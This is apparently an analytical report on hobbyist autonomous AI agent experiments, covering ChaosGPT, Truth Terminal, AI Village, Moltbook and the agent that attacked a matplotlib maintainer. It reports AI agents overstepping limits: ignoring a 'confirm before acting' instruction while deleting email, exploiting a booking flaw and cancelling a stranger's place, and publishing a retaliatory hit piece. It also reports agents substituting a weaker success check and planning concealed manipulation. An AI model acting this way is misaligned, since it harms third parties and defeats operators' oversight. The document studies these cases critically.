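# Hobbyist experiments with unrestricted autonomous AI agents: harm without malice

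## What is a hobbyist agent experiment?

A hobbyist agent experiment is a project in which a private person, meaning no harm, runs an AI agent, usually on the open internet, to see what it will do, amuse an audience or test an idea. Such projects became popular in the spring of 2023, when free software appeared that could turn a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) into a program that works towards a goal over many steps. Their popularity surged again in early 2026, when a program called OpenClaw gave such agents access to people's own computers, inboxes and chat accounts. The agents interact with people who never agreed to take part, and some of those people have been harmed.

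### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. If someone asks it how to cancel a hotel booking, it will explain, but the person still has to cancel it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can perform actions as well as describe them (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026, *Agents of Chaos*). The tools are ordinary software for tasks such as searching the web, running commands on a computer and sending email.

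The model itself produces only text. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, carries out the actions and supplies the loop, the tools, the memory and the schedule. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, illustrates this division of labour with an example in which the goal is to fix the failing tests for one file of code.

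1. The scaffold sends the model this goal, along with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model works out how to proceed. Its output is a request to use a tool, in this case to run the tests.
3. The scaffold runs them, gets three failures back, adds that result to the conversation and sends the whole thing to the model again.
4. The model now requests the contents of the two relevant files. On the pass after that it requests an edit and a fresh run of the tests, which all pass.
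5. The model's last output is a sentence reporting the fix. It contains no tool request, and so the loop ends.

Nobody typed anything between the goal and the report. The loop ended because the model stopped calling tools, and unless the person in charge had set a cap, nothing else would have ended it. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of turns or on spending. According to the company's guide, this is fine for a well-defined task, but a request like "improve this codebase" can run long. A cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped the example before the edit. OpenClaw does have a default time limit, but it allows each attempt by a model to last up to 48 hours, according to *Agent loop*, a page of the project's documentation.

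Programmers set an agent's permissions separately from how long it can run. In the default mode of Anthropic's software, a tool not approved in advance needs approval when the model requests it. If the programmer has provided no way to ask for approval, the software refuses the request. Looser modes approve some or all requests automatically. The loop continues after a refusal, and the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not go on.

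An agent's operator is the person who sets it up, gives it its goal and can switch it off. Shapira and colleagues call this person the "owner" and the company that supplies the model the "provider". The provider influences the agent's behaviour through training, and the operator does so through written instructions and permissions. A third party is a person or organisation that the agent affects but that never agreed to deal with it.

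Such agents vary widely in how much they do by themselves. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers interact for two weeks with agents that ran around the clock on OpenClaw, with their own email accounts and free use of the command line. Humans still started most of what the agents did. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions. On a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, Shapira and colleagues rated them about 2, meaning they could carry out a defined sub-task alone but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back. Faulty scheduling software, which the project has since reworked, may have caused some of this passivity. Even an agent with a low score may harm third parties, because it can do damage within a single errand if it cannot tell when to hand the task back.

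### Auto-GPT and OpenClaw

Auto-GPT is one of two scaffolds that recur in these experiments. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the small software company Significant Gravitas, put it online on 30 March 2023 (Kahn 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). It fed the outputs of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, back into further requests to achieve "whatever goal you set", in the words of the project's description (Significant Gravitas, *Auto-GPT*). By default it paused after each action so the operator could authorise the next command, authorise several in a row or quit.

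The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw and first released it under another name in November 2025. It runs on the operator's own device, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Discord, and connects a model of the operator's choice to tools, a lasting memory and a schedule. On every turn, the model also receives a set of plain-text files, including a persona file that describes the agent's identity and how it should behave.

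The schedule changes the loop described above, because a run no longer has to begin with a person. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first set-up creates a job named "Proactive check" that normally starts the agent every 30 minutes. Unless the operator edits or deletes the job, the agent runs about 48 times a day, whether or not anyone is at the keyboard.

People's worries have changed as well. In 2023 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that the most immediate risk was an accidental large bill from OpenAI, which charged for every request the loop made. That would harm the operator, but an agent with access to the operator's email, files and accounts can harm many more people.

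### Where the model runs, and who can change it

Every scaffold needs a model, and where that model runs determines who besides the operator can see or stop what the agent does. With a hosted model, the scaffold sends each request over the internet to a company's computers, and the company can charge for it, check it, refuse it or close the account. A locally run model runs on the operator's own hardware, so no company receives the requests.

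Running a model locally requires a copy of it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download, run and alter. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read AI blog, noted a typical release that August, Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and a standard open-source licence. Companies also rent out open-weight models as a hosted service, so people who use these models don't always run them locally.

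Before release, developers usually put a model through safety tuning, which trains it to decline harmful requests and behave within limits. The effects of that training are stored in the model's parameters, which users of a hosted model cannot alter but anyone who has downloaded them can. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has deliberately altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Most operators of open-weight models do not need to do this, since the model works well without it. Shapira and colleagues ran four of their agents on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus, a proprietary one, using the same scaffold for both.

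People describe OpenClaw as running on their laptop, but only the scaffold necessarily does. The model may be thousands of miles away. According to the project's announcement of version 2.0 in August 2026, installation now starts from whatever is already on the computer: a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key (a code that lets software use a hosted model and bills the holder) or a local model. If the operator uses a subscription or an API key, a company still handles every request the agent makes.

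### What "unrestricted" can mean

People use the word "unrestricted" for agents that lack quite different things.

"Unrestricted" may refer to the model. An uncensored model has lost its safety tuning, so it will attempt tasks that the original would have declined.

"Unrestricted" may mean that the agent acts without approval. Auto-GPT (now AutoGPT) offered a "continuous mode" that removed the pause after each action, and the project still documents the mode with a warning that it "may cause your AI to run forever" or do things the operator would not usually authorise. An approval step has to be built into the scaffold. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her email in bulk anyway, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Her instruction was only text in the model's input, and nothing in the software blocked the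 deletions until she agreed. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer, so an operator's ability to switch an agent off may depend on being near the computer.

"Unrestricted" may also refer to the goal. An open-ended goal has no stated end point, no budget and no list of permitted means. For example, "Grow my following" has no point at which the agent is finished, unlike "Book me a place in Thursday's class", though neither goal limits the means the agent may use.

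An agent can be unrestricted in one of these respects and ordinary in the others. ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT whose operator in 2023 gave it the goal of destroying humanity, had a goal without limits and ran in continuous mode, but its model was OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Shapira and colleagues placed no restrictions on their agents' tool use and let the agents rewrite their own instructions, but the models still had their safety tuning. A remedy for one kind of missing restriction may therefore do nothing about another. For example, removing every open-weight model would not have stopped ChaosGPT from running.

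### Three kinds of operator

Security specialists begin with a threat model, a description of who may cause harm, how, and why. A shop's threat model might include staff who take cash from the till because they are short of money, and burglars who come through the back window to steal stock. A better lock on the window doesn't stop staff from taking cash. Motive matters because many precautions work by discouraging or detecting a particular intention, and they fail when that intention is absent.

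With AI agents, the obvious person to worry about is the malicious operator. Krebs on Security reports that in February 2026 Amazon's cloud division described a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills who had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. The attacker used one service mainly to build tools and plan, and a second for help when stuck inside a victim's network. Amazon did not call these services agents, so the case is an imperfect match for the loop described above. But the attacker clearly intended harm, at one point submitting the full layout of a victim's network, including confirmed passwords, and asking for a step-by-step plan to get further in.

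The ordinary user wants an errand done, and the agent goes wrong while doing it. In August 2026 an Australian named Andrew, who worked for an AI company, asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude to book him into a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software and used it to book classes months earlier than the system was meant to allow (Sharma, 2026, *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC). Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a class that week, and he asked if the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had tested whether it could cancel the reservation of the person in first place, that the cancellation had gone through, and that "you've moved from #4 to #3 already" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*).

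Andrew had not asked for anyone's removal. The gym case shows that a third party can lose out to an agent even when its goal is modest, it runs on a mainstream commercial model, and its operator only wants to exercise. One case is too little evidence for the broader conclusion drawn by Schneier, a security expert, that AIs will find and exploit any vulnerability there is.

A hobbyist experimenter is an operator who acts in a private capacity, out of curiosity or for amusement, and does not seek to harm others. The purpose is to see how the agent behaves. People often put a case from early 2026 under this heading. An account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, who helps to maintain the library, closed the request. The account belonged to an OpenClaw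 agent, which responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, as Willison (2026) describes. Willison gives no motive for whoever set the agent up. Without one, the case could in principle belong under any of the three headings, because Shambaugh saw the agent's conduct but not its operator's reasons.

The line between experimenters and ordinary users is not sharp. According to Krebs on Security, Yue was trying out OpenClaw, but on her own inbox. Andrew's agent described its cancellation of a stranger's place as a test, though Andrew was not testing anything. A workable way to distinguish the two groups is by what the operator would have counted as success. Andrew wanted a place in the class and would have been content never to learn how the agent got it. An experimenter may count an agent's behavior as a success because it was unforeseen, and so has a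 motive to remove restrictions that an ordinary user would leave in place.

The question is whether that difference is large enough to matter. If hobbyist experimenters are only ordinary users with odder goals, whatever protects third parties from a careless errand should also protect them from a careless experiment, and a separate threat model is unnecessary. But if hobbyists cause harm in a different way, defences designed for criminals or for errands could fail to prevent it.

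## What have people set agents loose to do for show or out of curiosity?

The public knows about such experiments mostly from a few cases that made the news. The first came six days after Auto-GPT went online.

### ChaosGPT, April 2023

On 5 April 2023 an anonymous programmer posted a YouTube video of a modified Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT. Users set up Auto-GPT by giving it a name, a character and a list of goals. The operator described ChaosGPT as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder. Its five goals, as Fox News lists them, were to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance", spread chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and become immortal. ChaosGPT could browse the web, read and write files, run code and call on other GPT agents. It ran in continuous mode, so nobody had to approve its steps.

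ChaosGPT began with a Google search for "most destructive weapons", which turned up the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then started a second agent to do more of the research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to get it to ignore its programming, failed, and went back to searching alone, as Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) recounts. ChaosGPT also had a Twitter account, which had two tweets and 19 followers when Vice looked. The first video of ChaosGPT runs for about 25 minutes and ends with nothing accomplished.

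Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* reports that in a second video, ChaosGPT ranked its goals by how achievable they were and put manipulation first, because destroying humanity might take "more power and resources, which I currently do not have". It planned to win people over on Twitter while concealing its intentions. It then tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed", with the hashtags #Domination and #Control. By then it had about 2,600 followers, and its tweets got fewer than a hundred likes each.

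Reports differ on which model ChaosGPT used. Fox News and Futurism linked it to GPT-4, but both were repeating general descriptions of Auto-GPT. According to Know Your Meme, the video's description mentions only OpenAI's official API. The Decoder says ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which is plausible because Auto-GPT's page on PyPI, a download site for Python software, documents a "gpt3only" setting. Vice mentions GPT-3.5 only for the second agent. GPT-3.5 is more likely, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI hosted the model in either case.

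ChaosGPT achieved nothing, mainly because its tools gave it access only to a search engine and a Twitter account, which it could not use to obtain a nuclear weapon. Safety tuning seems to have played a smaller part. It probably explains why the second agent refused, but the main loop kept going, perhaps because each step, such as looking up the Tsar Bomba or posting a boastful tweet, was harmless in itself.

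### Truth Terminal, 2024

Truth Terminal was an account on X (formerly Twitter) that became famous for money. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, fine-tuned an open-weight, 70-billion-parameter Llama model using conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus, and gave it limited autonomy to post (CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*). The training text came to about 500 megabytes. In that interview, Ayrey mentions no goal that he set for it. He called the project "a study in memetic contagion", meaning the spread of ideas from person to person.

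In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave the bot Truth Terminal $50,000 in cryptocurrency to pursue its projects (Walker, 2024, *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*). The bot kept posting about a mock religion based on Goatse, a notoriously obscene internet image. That autumn an anonymous user of pump.fun, a site where anyone can issue a cryptocurrency, created a coin called Goatseus Maximus, and the bot endorsed it. The coin's market value passed $500 million in little more than a week, according to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024). Truth Terminal's own holding was worth more than a million dollars on paper, and headlines called the bot the first AI millionaire.

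The bot had done much less than the headlines implied. It did not create the coin, and its holdings were gifts from strangers, as the blog amistrongeryet pointed out. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) say in *Truth Terminal* that the grant sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token, but even they credit an anonymous developer with making it. The market value was also partly fictional, because it was the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence, and nobody could have sold them all at that price. The bot did not post entirely by itself either. Ayrey told CIP that he selects among branches of its output and steers towards novelty, and he doubted that it fitted the usual idea of an agent. In this report's terms it is a borderline case, because it runs in a loop with only one tool and a person intervenes in its output.

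The people risking money were the coin's buyers, who had chosen to speculate. Most of them presumably knew the coin was a joke.

### AI Village's acts of kindness, December 2025

The next case involved strangers who had not chosen to take part. AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which agents, each with a computer and a Google account, pursue a goal that changes every week or so. It shows what agents can do with a goal that is clearly not malicious, but it is not evidence of how hobbyists behave, because the organiser, Sage, is a nonprofit with staff and a research purpose.

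On 22 December 2025 the organisers gave ten agents a new goal, which was to spend the rest of the week being kind to people in as many "wonderful" ways as possible, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The run lasted until 26 December and took 19 agent hours.

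The agents chose to send thank-you emails. On the first day Claude Opus 4.5 sent eleven and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent twenty-four, mostly to software developers and people in AI. Haiku wrote to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, on Christmas Eve and to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on Christmas Day. AI Digest puts the total in the hundreds, although the highest running tally it gives is 157 acts. A Claude model wrote AI Digest's account, which carries a warning about inaccuracies, so the exact figures may be wrong.

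The agents also changed the test for success. The organisers had asked for proof that people appreciated the gesture, but the agents instead checked that each email had been sent, looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then for the message in the Sent folder. Only one warm reply is recorded, from a recipient who ran a chair-caning business.

One of the Christmas Day emails went to Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language. He posted it online and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry". *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the Village's public logs. Opus found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email even when their profile hides it. It then wrote and sent six paragraphs of gratitude in about six minutes, over several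 short sessions. The email ended with a notice that Pike was dealing with an AI system and that conversations with it were published online by default.

Other recipients complained directly. The programmer Dan Abramov wrote that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed the matter. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied "Stop."

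Willison objected to the agents emailing strangers at all without human review. A month earlier, the organisers had published a post about roughly 300 emails that the Village's Claude agents had sent to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most contained factual errors or inventions, and the agents had made up most of the addresses. Willison thought the post missed the main problem by focusing on the errors. He also disliked the "Claude Opus 4.5" signature, which led some readers to blame Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

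Adam Binksmith, the Village's co-creator, replied that the agents needed email so that the organisers could see how they handled real tasks, such as running a merchandise store. He thought that the time wasted was "pretty minimal" but conceded that he should probably have acted when the agents began emailing organisations during an earlier goal about poverty. Hawking quotes him in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* defending the observation of agents with open-ended goals as "generally valuable and important". Binksmith is probably right that little time was wasted, but neither Pike nor Abramov was complaining about that.

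On 26 December the organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and then to leave GitHub alone. The agents complied, and spent the rest of the day writing a guide to kindness by consent. The new rules were only instructions, like the one that failed to protect Summer Yue's inbox. Willison first thought cutting off the email accounts would have been better. Then he realised that agents with free use of a computer could register for webmail elsewhere, so some instruction was unavoidable.

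### Moltbook, 2026

Moltbook was an experiment that anyone could join. In January 2026 the developer Matt Schlicht told an OpenClaw agent to build a forum like Reddit where only AI agents would post. Krebs on Security quoted him as saying, "How can we not give AI a place to hang out." People sent their own agents, running on whatever models they had. The site's instruction file had each agent check in every four hours or more, with no end point, and offered ideas for posts, such as "share something you helped your human with today".

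Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Andrej Karpathy, formerly director of AI at Tesla, shared a post that called for spaces where humans could not watch. Business Today (2026) reported that MIT Technology Review had found that a person pretending to be a bot wrote the post.

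The security firm Wiz found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a human with a script (Fortune (2026)). It also found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents, according to a second Fortune report (2026). Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes the magazine's verdict that even the posts bots did write were "more puppetry than autonomy". One expert quoted there went too far in saying that nothing happens without explicit human direction, since OpenClaw's schedule can start an agent with nobody present.

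Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used that schedule to estimate how much of the activity people had prompted. An agent left to its timer should post at fairly even intervals, and human prompting makes the intervals less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so an agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

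Li then traced six viral themes to the first account that posted about each. None of those accounts was clearly autonomous. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts. The first anti-human post came from an account in the middle range, but such posts became about seven times rarer after a shutdown that forced operators to reconnect their agents. The habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's instruction file. The result for claims about a secret language was inconclusive.

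These percentages are less certain than they look. Li had no sample of posts whose origin was known, and the five-post minimum excluded 82% of accounts. The main check on the method was the shutdown. Li reports that irregular accounts returned first, which would be expected if attentive operators ran them, but elsewhere the paper attributes a burst of regular posting to scheduled agents resuming before the humans did. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Uneven timing does not prove that a person was involved, because a script that posts in bursts would also score as irregular. Even when a person did prompt a post, they may have typed only "post something about consciousness" and left the writing to the model.

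Other timing evidence points to a good deal of real automation. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that about 60% of posts got no comments, but when a post did get one, the first typically came within 55 seconds. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes an account that posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. No person can type that fast, but the speed doesn't show who gave the instructions. Activity also peaked during North American and European business hours. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026), citing *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), takes this as a sign that operators often triggered the posts, though laptops that their owners close at night might produce the same pattern.

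Some of the most famous posts were fakes, and nobody could tell from the site which of the others were genuine. The share of posts that agents produced unprompted remains unknown.

The harm fell mostly on people who had joined in. Fortune reported that the site's database was open to anyone on the internet, which exposed thousands of private messages, over 35,000 email addresses and the API keys of 1.5 million agents. Brach and colleagues found that the agents had also publicly posted API keys, passwords and the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets.

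Brach and colleagues also tested whether Moltbook's text could make future models worse if it ended up in their training data. They trained a small open-weight model on it, and the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 37% to 19%. But training on the same amount of human writing from Reddit lowered the score to 21%, so little of the damage was specific to agents' writing. They concluded that Moltbook was closer to a "harmless slopocalypse" than to a catastrophe, though they did not rule out rarer dangers. In March 2026 Meta bought the site and hired its founders, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* (2026).

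### How the cases changed, and how publicity chose them

ChaosGPT had by far the worst goal of the four and did the least damage, while the agents told to be kind annoyed many strangers. The wording of a goal is therefore a poor guide to the harm an agent does. The agent's access seems to matter more. In 2023 ChaosGPT could use a search engine and had 19 followers. By the end of 2025 the Village's agents had working email accounts and a way to find addresses that people had hidden. Many of the agents that joined Moltbook a month later had their operators' passwords.

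The people affected also changed, though the pattern is less clear. ChaosGPT affected almost nobody, Truth Terminal's followers risked their own money, and the Village's agents wrote to people who had never heard of the project. Moltbook's victims were largely its own participants, but other agents of the same period imposed on volunteers. One, MJ Rathbun, attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post. Another, Tom, had been writing Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia blocked Tom, and Lewis quotes the blog post in which it complained of being "interrogated about whether I was real enough". The models had also become much more capable, so better tools were not the only reason 2026 differed from 2023.

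Four famous cases are a poor sample, because an agent built to be watched is far more likely to be noticed than one tried out quietly at home. ChaosGPT, for example, came with its own YouTube channel. Stories in which the AI appears to act alone also get more publicity. As amistrongeryet warned after the Truth Terminal affair, startling reports about AI often turn out to involve a hoax or a person helping behind the scenes. Karpathy's post involved a hoax, and Ayrey's selection of outputs comes close to helping behind the scenes.

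Harm that attracts no publicity can also go unnoticed. The Village's agents had sent some 300 emails to charities and journalists before the kindness goal, and the organisers changed the rules only after well-known programmers objected. If Opus had thanked only obscure developers, the story might never have spread beyond the Village's own website. Willison could reconstruct it because Sage publishes its agents' logs, which a private operator has no reason to do. Most experiments probably leave less evidence. Three quarters of the Moltbook accounts that Li first classed as autonomous never posted again, and Li suspects that many were abandoned trials. Nobody knows how many such trials there have been, so the famous cases can show what is possible but not how often an experiment goes wrong.

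## What happened when an agent attacked a volunteer who rejected its code?

The attack on Scott Shambaugh by the agent MJ Rathbun is the best documented of these cases. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes it in four long posts, the operator published a statement and the agent's persona file, and GitHub recorded the time of everything the agent did there. Outsiders still cannot be sure who decided on the attack.

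### From a rejected code change to an apology

Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month and relies on volunteers like Shambaugh. Coding agents had caused a surge of poor contributions, so the project began to require that a person be involved in any new code and show that they understood it. The blog jmason.ie (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's explanation of the rule.

The agent picked up a task meant for beginners. Shambaugh had found that replacing one function with a faster one would give a small speed improvement. He writes that he spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than the edit would have taken, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from making the change.

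According to its own log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (11 February 2026), the agent found three places where the replacement was safe and measured a drop from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. It then submitted the change. Mossdorf reports in *WTF* that Shambaugh closed the request, noting that the contributor's website described it as an OpenClaw agent and that the task was for humans.

According to the log, the attack was over only two hours after the agent submitted its code. The agent used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and past work, under a comment that reads "Research the target". It found at least seven accepted changes of the same type, including one with a 25% speed-up. It then published a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", arguing that only prejudice could explain accepting his 25% speed-up while refusing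 its own 36% one. Finally, it posted a link to the post under the closed request.

This part of the log is headed "Counterattack", and its listed lessons include "Research is weaponizable". The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", to consider appealing to the other maintainers, and to record future incidents as a case for "AI contributor rights". The log contains no mention of the task's purpose, which was to teach someone. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from a human either.

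Shambaugh then plotted the account's GitHub activity, using a method suggested by a reader, Robert Lehmann. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. Shambaugh puts the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour run. About a day after the attack, during the same run, the agent apologized in a post titled "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", but it left the original post online. It wrote that it had crossed a line, and promised to read projects' guidelines more carefully and to write about the work instead of the people.

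About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes how the technology site Ars Technica then covered the affair using quotations that Shambaugh had never written. Ars Technica retracted its article and admitted that AI had made up the quotations. Shambaugh considers himself an unusually well-prepared target, because he knew at once that he was dealing with an AI and could spend hours that day drafting his own account. He still wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that the situation had "completely upended my life", though he did not expect lasting damage.

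The agent kept running for six days after the attack, offering code to other projects and blogging about it, while Shambaugh publicly asked its operator to get in touch. Its activity on GitHub ended only after the operator came forward and Shambaugh asked for a shutdown.

### The operator's account

The operator, who remained anonymous, described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The goal was to find and fix bugs in such software and submit the fixes. It specified no projects and had no end point.

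The agent had its own accounts and ran on OpenClaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the rest of the operator's system. The operator switched between several models from different providers so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. These arrangements protected the operator's data and privacy but did nothing for the maintainers, as several people on Hacker News complained. The operator had considered the maintainers but thought that "at worst" they could close a request and block the account.

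The operator chose to supervise the agent lightly, and told it to set up its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions, finding new projects and replying to comments. The agent also had to keep a blog, so the operator could read about its work there instead of receiving messages. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

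The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. (The statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context shows that a "not" is missing.) When the agent reported the negative reaction to its post, the only reply, by the operator's account, was "you should act more professional". Shambaugh notes that the operator never explained why the agent kept running.

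### The persona file

OpenClaw's persona file is called SOUL.md. Rathbun's begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" The first sentence also appears in OpenClaw's default file, where "You're becoming someone" follows it, and the agent's website openly stated what it was. One Hacker News commenter's claim that the file was malicious because this sentence told the agent to pose as a human is therefore unconvincing. The flattery that follows may have mattered more, because an agent that has been told it is a god of programming has less reason to suspect that a maintainer knows something it doesn't.

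Some other lines were close to the defaults. The default "Have opinions" had become "Have strong opinions", with an instruction to stop hedging. Another line told the agent to be resourceful and to ask only if it was stuck. Looking up Shambaugh's record fit that instruction, and the operator's short messages had also discouraged the agent from asking.

The line "Don't stand down" best fits the attack. It goes on to tell the agent to hold its ground if it is right, to push back when necessary, and not to let "humans or AI" bully it. The agent had some grounds to think it was right if the only question was whether the code ran faster. But the file didn't explain how to tell bullying from an ordinary refusal, or limit how hard the agent could push. The lines "Call things out" and "Champion Free Speech" could also be taken as reasons to push back in public.

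The file also contains restraints, including "charm over cruelty". A section headed "The Only Real Rule" tells the agent not to be "an asshole" and not to leak anything private, and permits everything else. The agent arguably broke the first of these commands but kept to the second, since Shambaugh's contributions were public. Its post also ran to 1,100 words, despite the line "Brevity is mandatory". Since the agent seems to have disregarded some lines, it may not have been following the others either, so attributing the attack to particular lines is partly guesswork. Running the same model with and without those lines would test such an explanation, but the operator did not say which model wrote the post, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the model as unidentified.

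Rathbun's file contains no instruction to harm anyone and no jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model past its safety tuning. Jailbreaks often use layered role-play, fake system commands or strings of odd characters. Shambaugh prints one for comparison with the file, which is written in ordinary English. He quotes the blogger Theahura, who called the file "a very tame configuration" and noted that the agent caused real harm anyway.

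It is less clear how a model with safety tuning could have written the post. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites. One of his readers replied that nobody would need to ask for a hit piece, because a request for an emotional argument against discrimination would produce much the same text. A Hacker News commenter similarly argued that AI companies train their models to value calling out hypocrisy and discrimination, and that this agent applied that value to a situation it misunderstood. That is consistent with the log, where the agent treats the rejection of its code as discrimination from start to finish. But these explanations all depend on the operator having published the real file.

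### Who decided on the attack?

Shambaugh gives odds of 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without being told to, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent and a human wrote the post or produced it in an ordinary chat session. These figures are his personal judgement, not the result of a calculation. He has studied the evidence more closely than anyone else, but he was also the target of the post.

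The evidence against a human posing as an agent is strong. A person working by hand would have had to keep going for 59 hours without a night's sleep. The agent's posts, of about a thousand words each, came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and they contained invented facts and the heavy formatting typical of AI text. The operator's statement, by contrast, rambles and has spelling mistakes. Its curly apostrophes, where the agent's posts have straight ones, suggest that somebody typed it in a word processor. In favour of a human, Shambaugh notes that no agent was known to have done anything like this before, and he cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. This seems to be Li's figure, and Li measured only how irregularly accounts posted, so it is poor evidence that anyone faked an agent here.

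Most of this evidence, however, does not show whether the agent acted alone or on orders. An OpenClaw agent on a schedule would leave the same 59-hour trail even if its operator had prompted the attack with one angry sentence in the eighth hour. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but added that an operator could prompt such behaviour while staying in full control, which he called "trivial" to do.

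To show that nobody gave the order, Shambaugh relies on weaker signs:

- The operator said so, and eventually came forward when it would have been easier to stay silent.
- The agent wrote on GitHub that its operator had told it not to waste effort arguing with maintainers, and that this guidance came only after the incident. The same comment also seemed to say that the agent had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against putting much weight on it.
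- The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. There was also little reason to expect the post to go viral.
- The post stayed up after the apology, as if nobody was looking after the site.
- The persona file that the operator published matches the one in a later post by the agent, apart from several missing lines at the end. The operator could have written both.

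However, the operator is anonymous, waited six days and gave only a conditional apology ("If this 'experiment' personally harmed you"). Nobody can check the statement or the file. The operator could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, and may have wanted attention or enjoyed the hype around OpenClaw. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story took off on Hacker News, which would suggest a profit motive, though Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists are the more likely explanation. None of this shows that the operator ordered the attack, but the 75% estimate depends heavily on believing the operator.

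If the agent did act alone, it is still unclear who made its persona file so combative. The operator may have written it that way, and in that case Shambaugh regards the attack as a predictable result of negligence or apathy. Or the agent may have gradually rewritten the file, since OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation to update it. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared, and guessed that the file had gradually changed after the agent spent time on Moltbook.

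Shambaugh believes the operator wrote a few lines of the file and the agent added others. But the two lines that the operator could not account for look more human than most. The text under "Champion Free Speech" refers to the "USA 1st ammendment", and language models rarely misspell words like that. "Don't stand down" has curly apostrophes in the copy that Shambaugh reprinted, while the lines around it have straight ones, so it may have been pasted in from somewhere else. This is only a hint, because some models also produce curly apostrophes. The file also included an instruction to inform the user of any change, so an operator who received such notices could have seen the drift.

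### The case for human role-play

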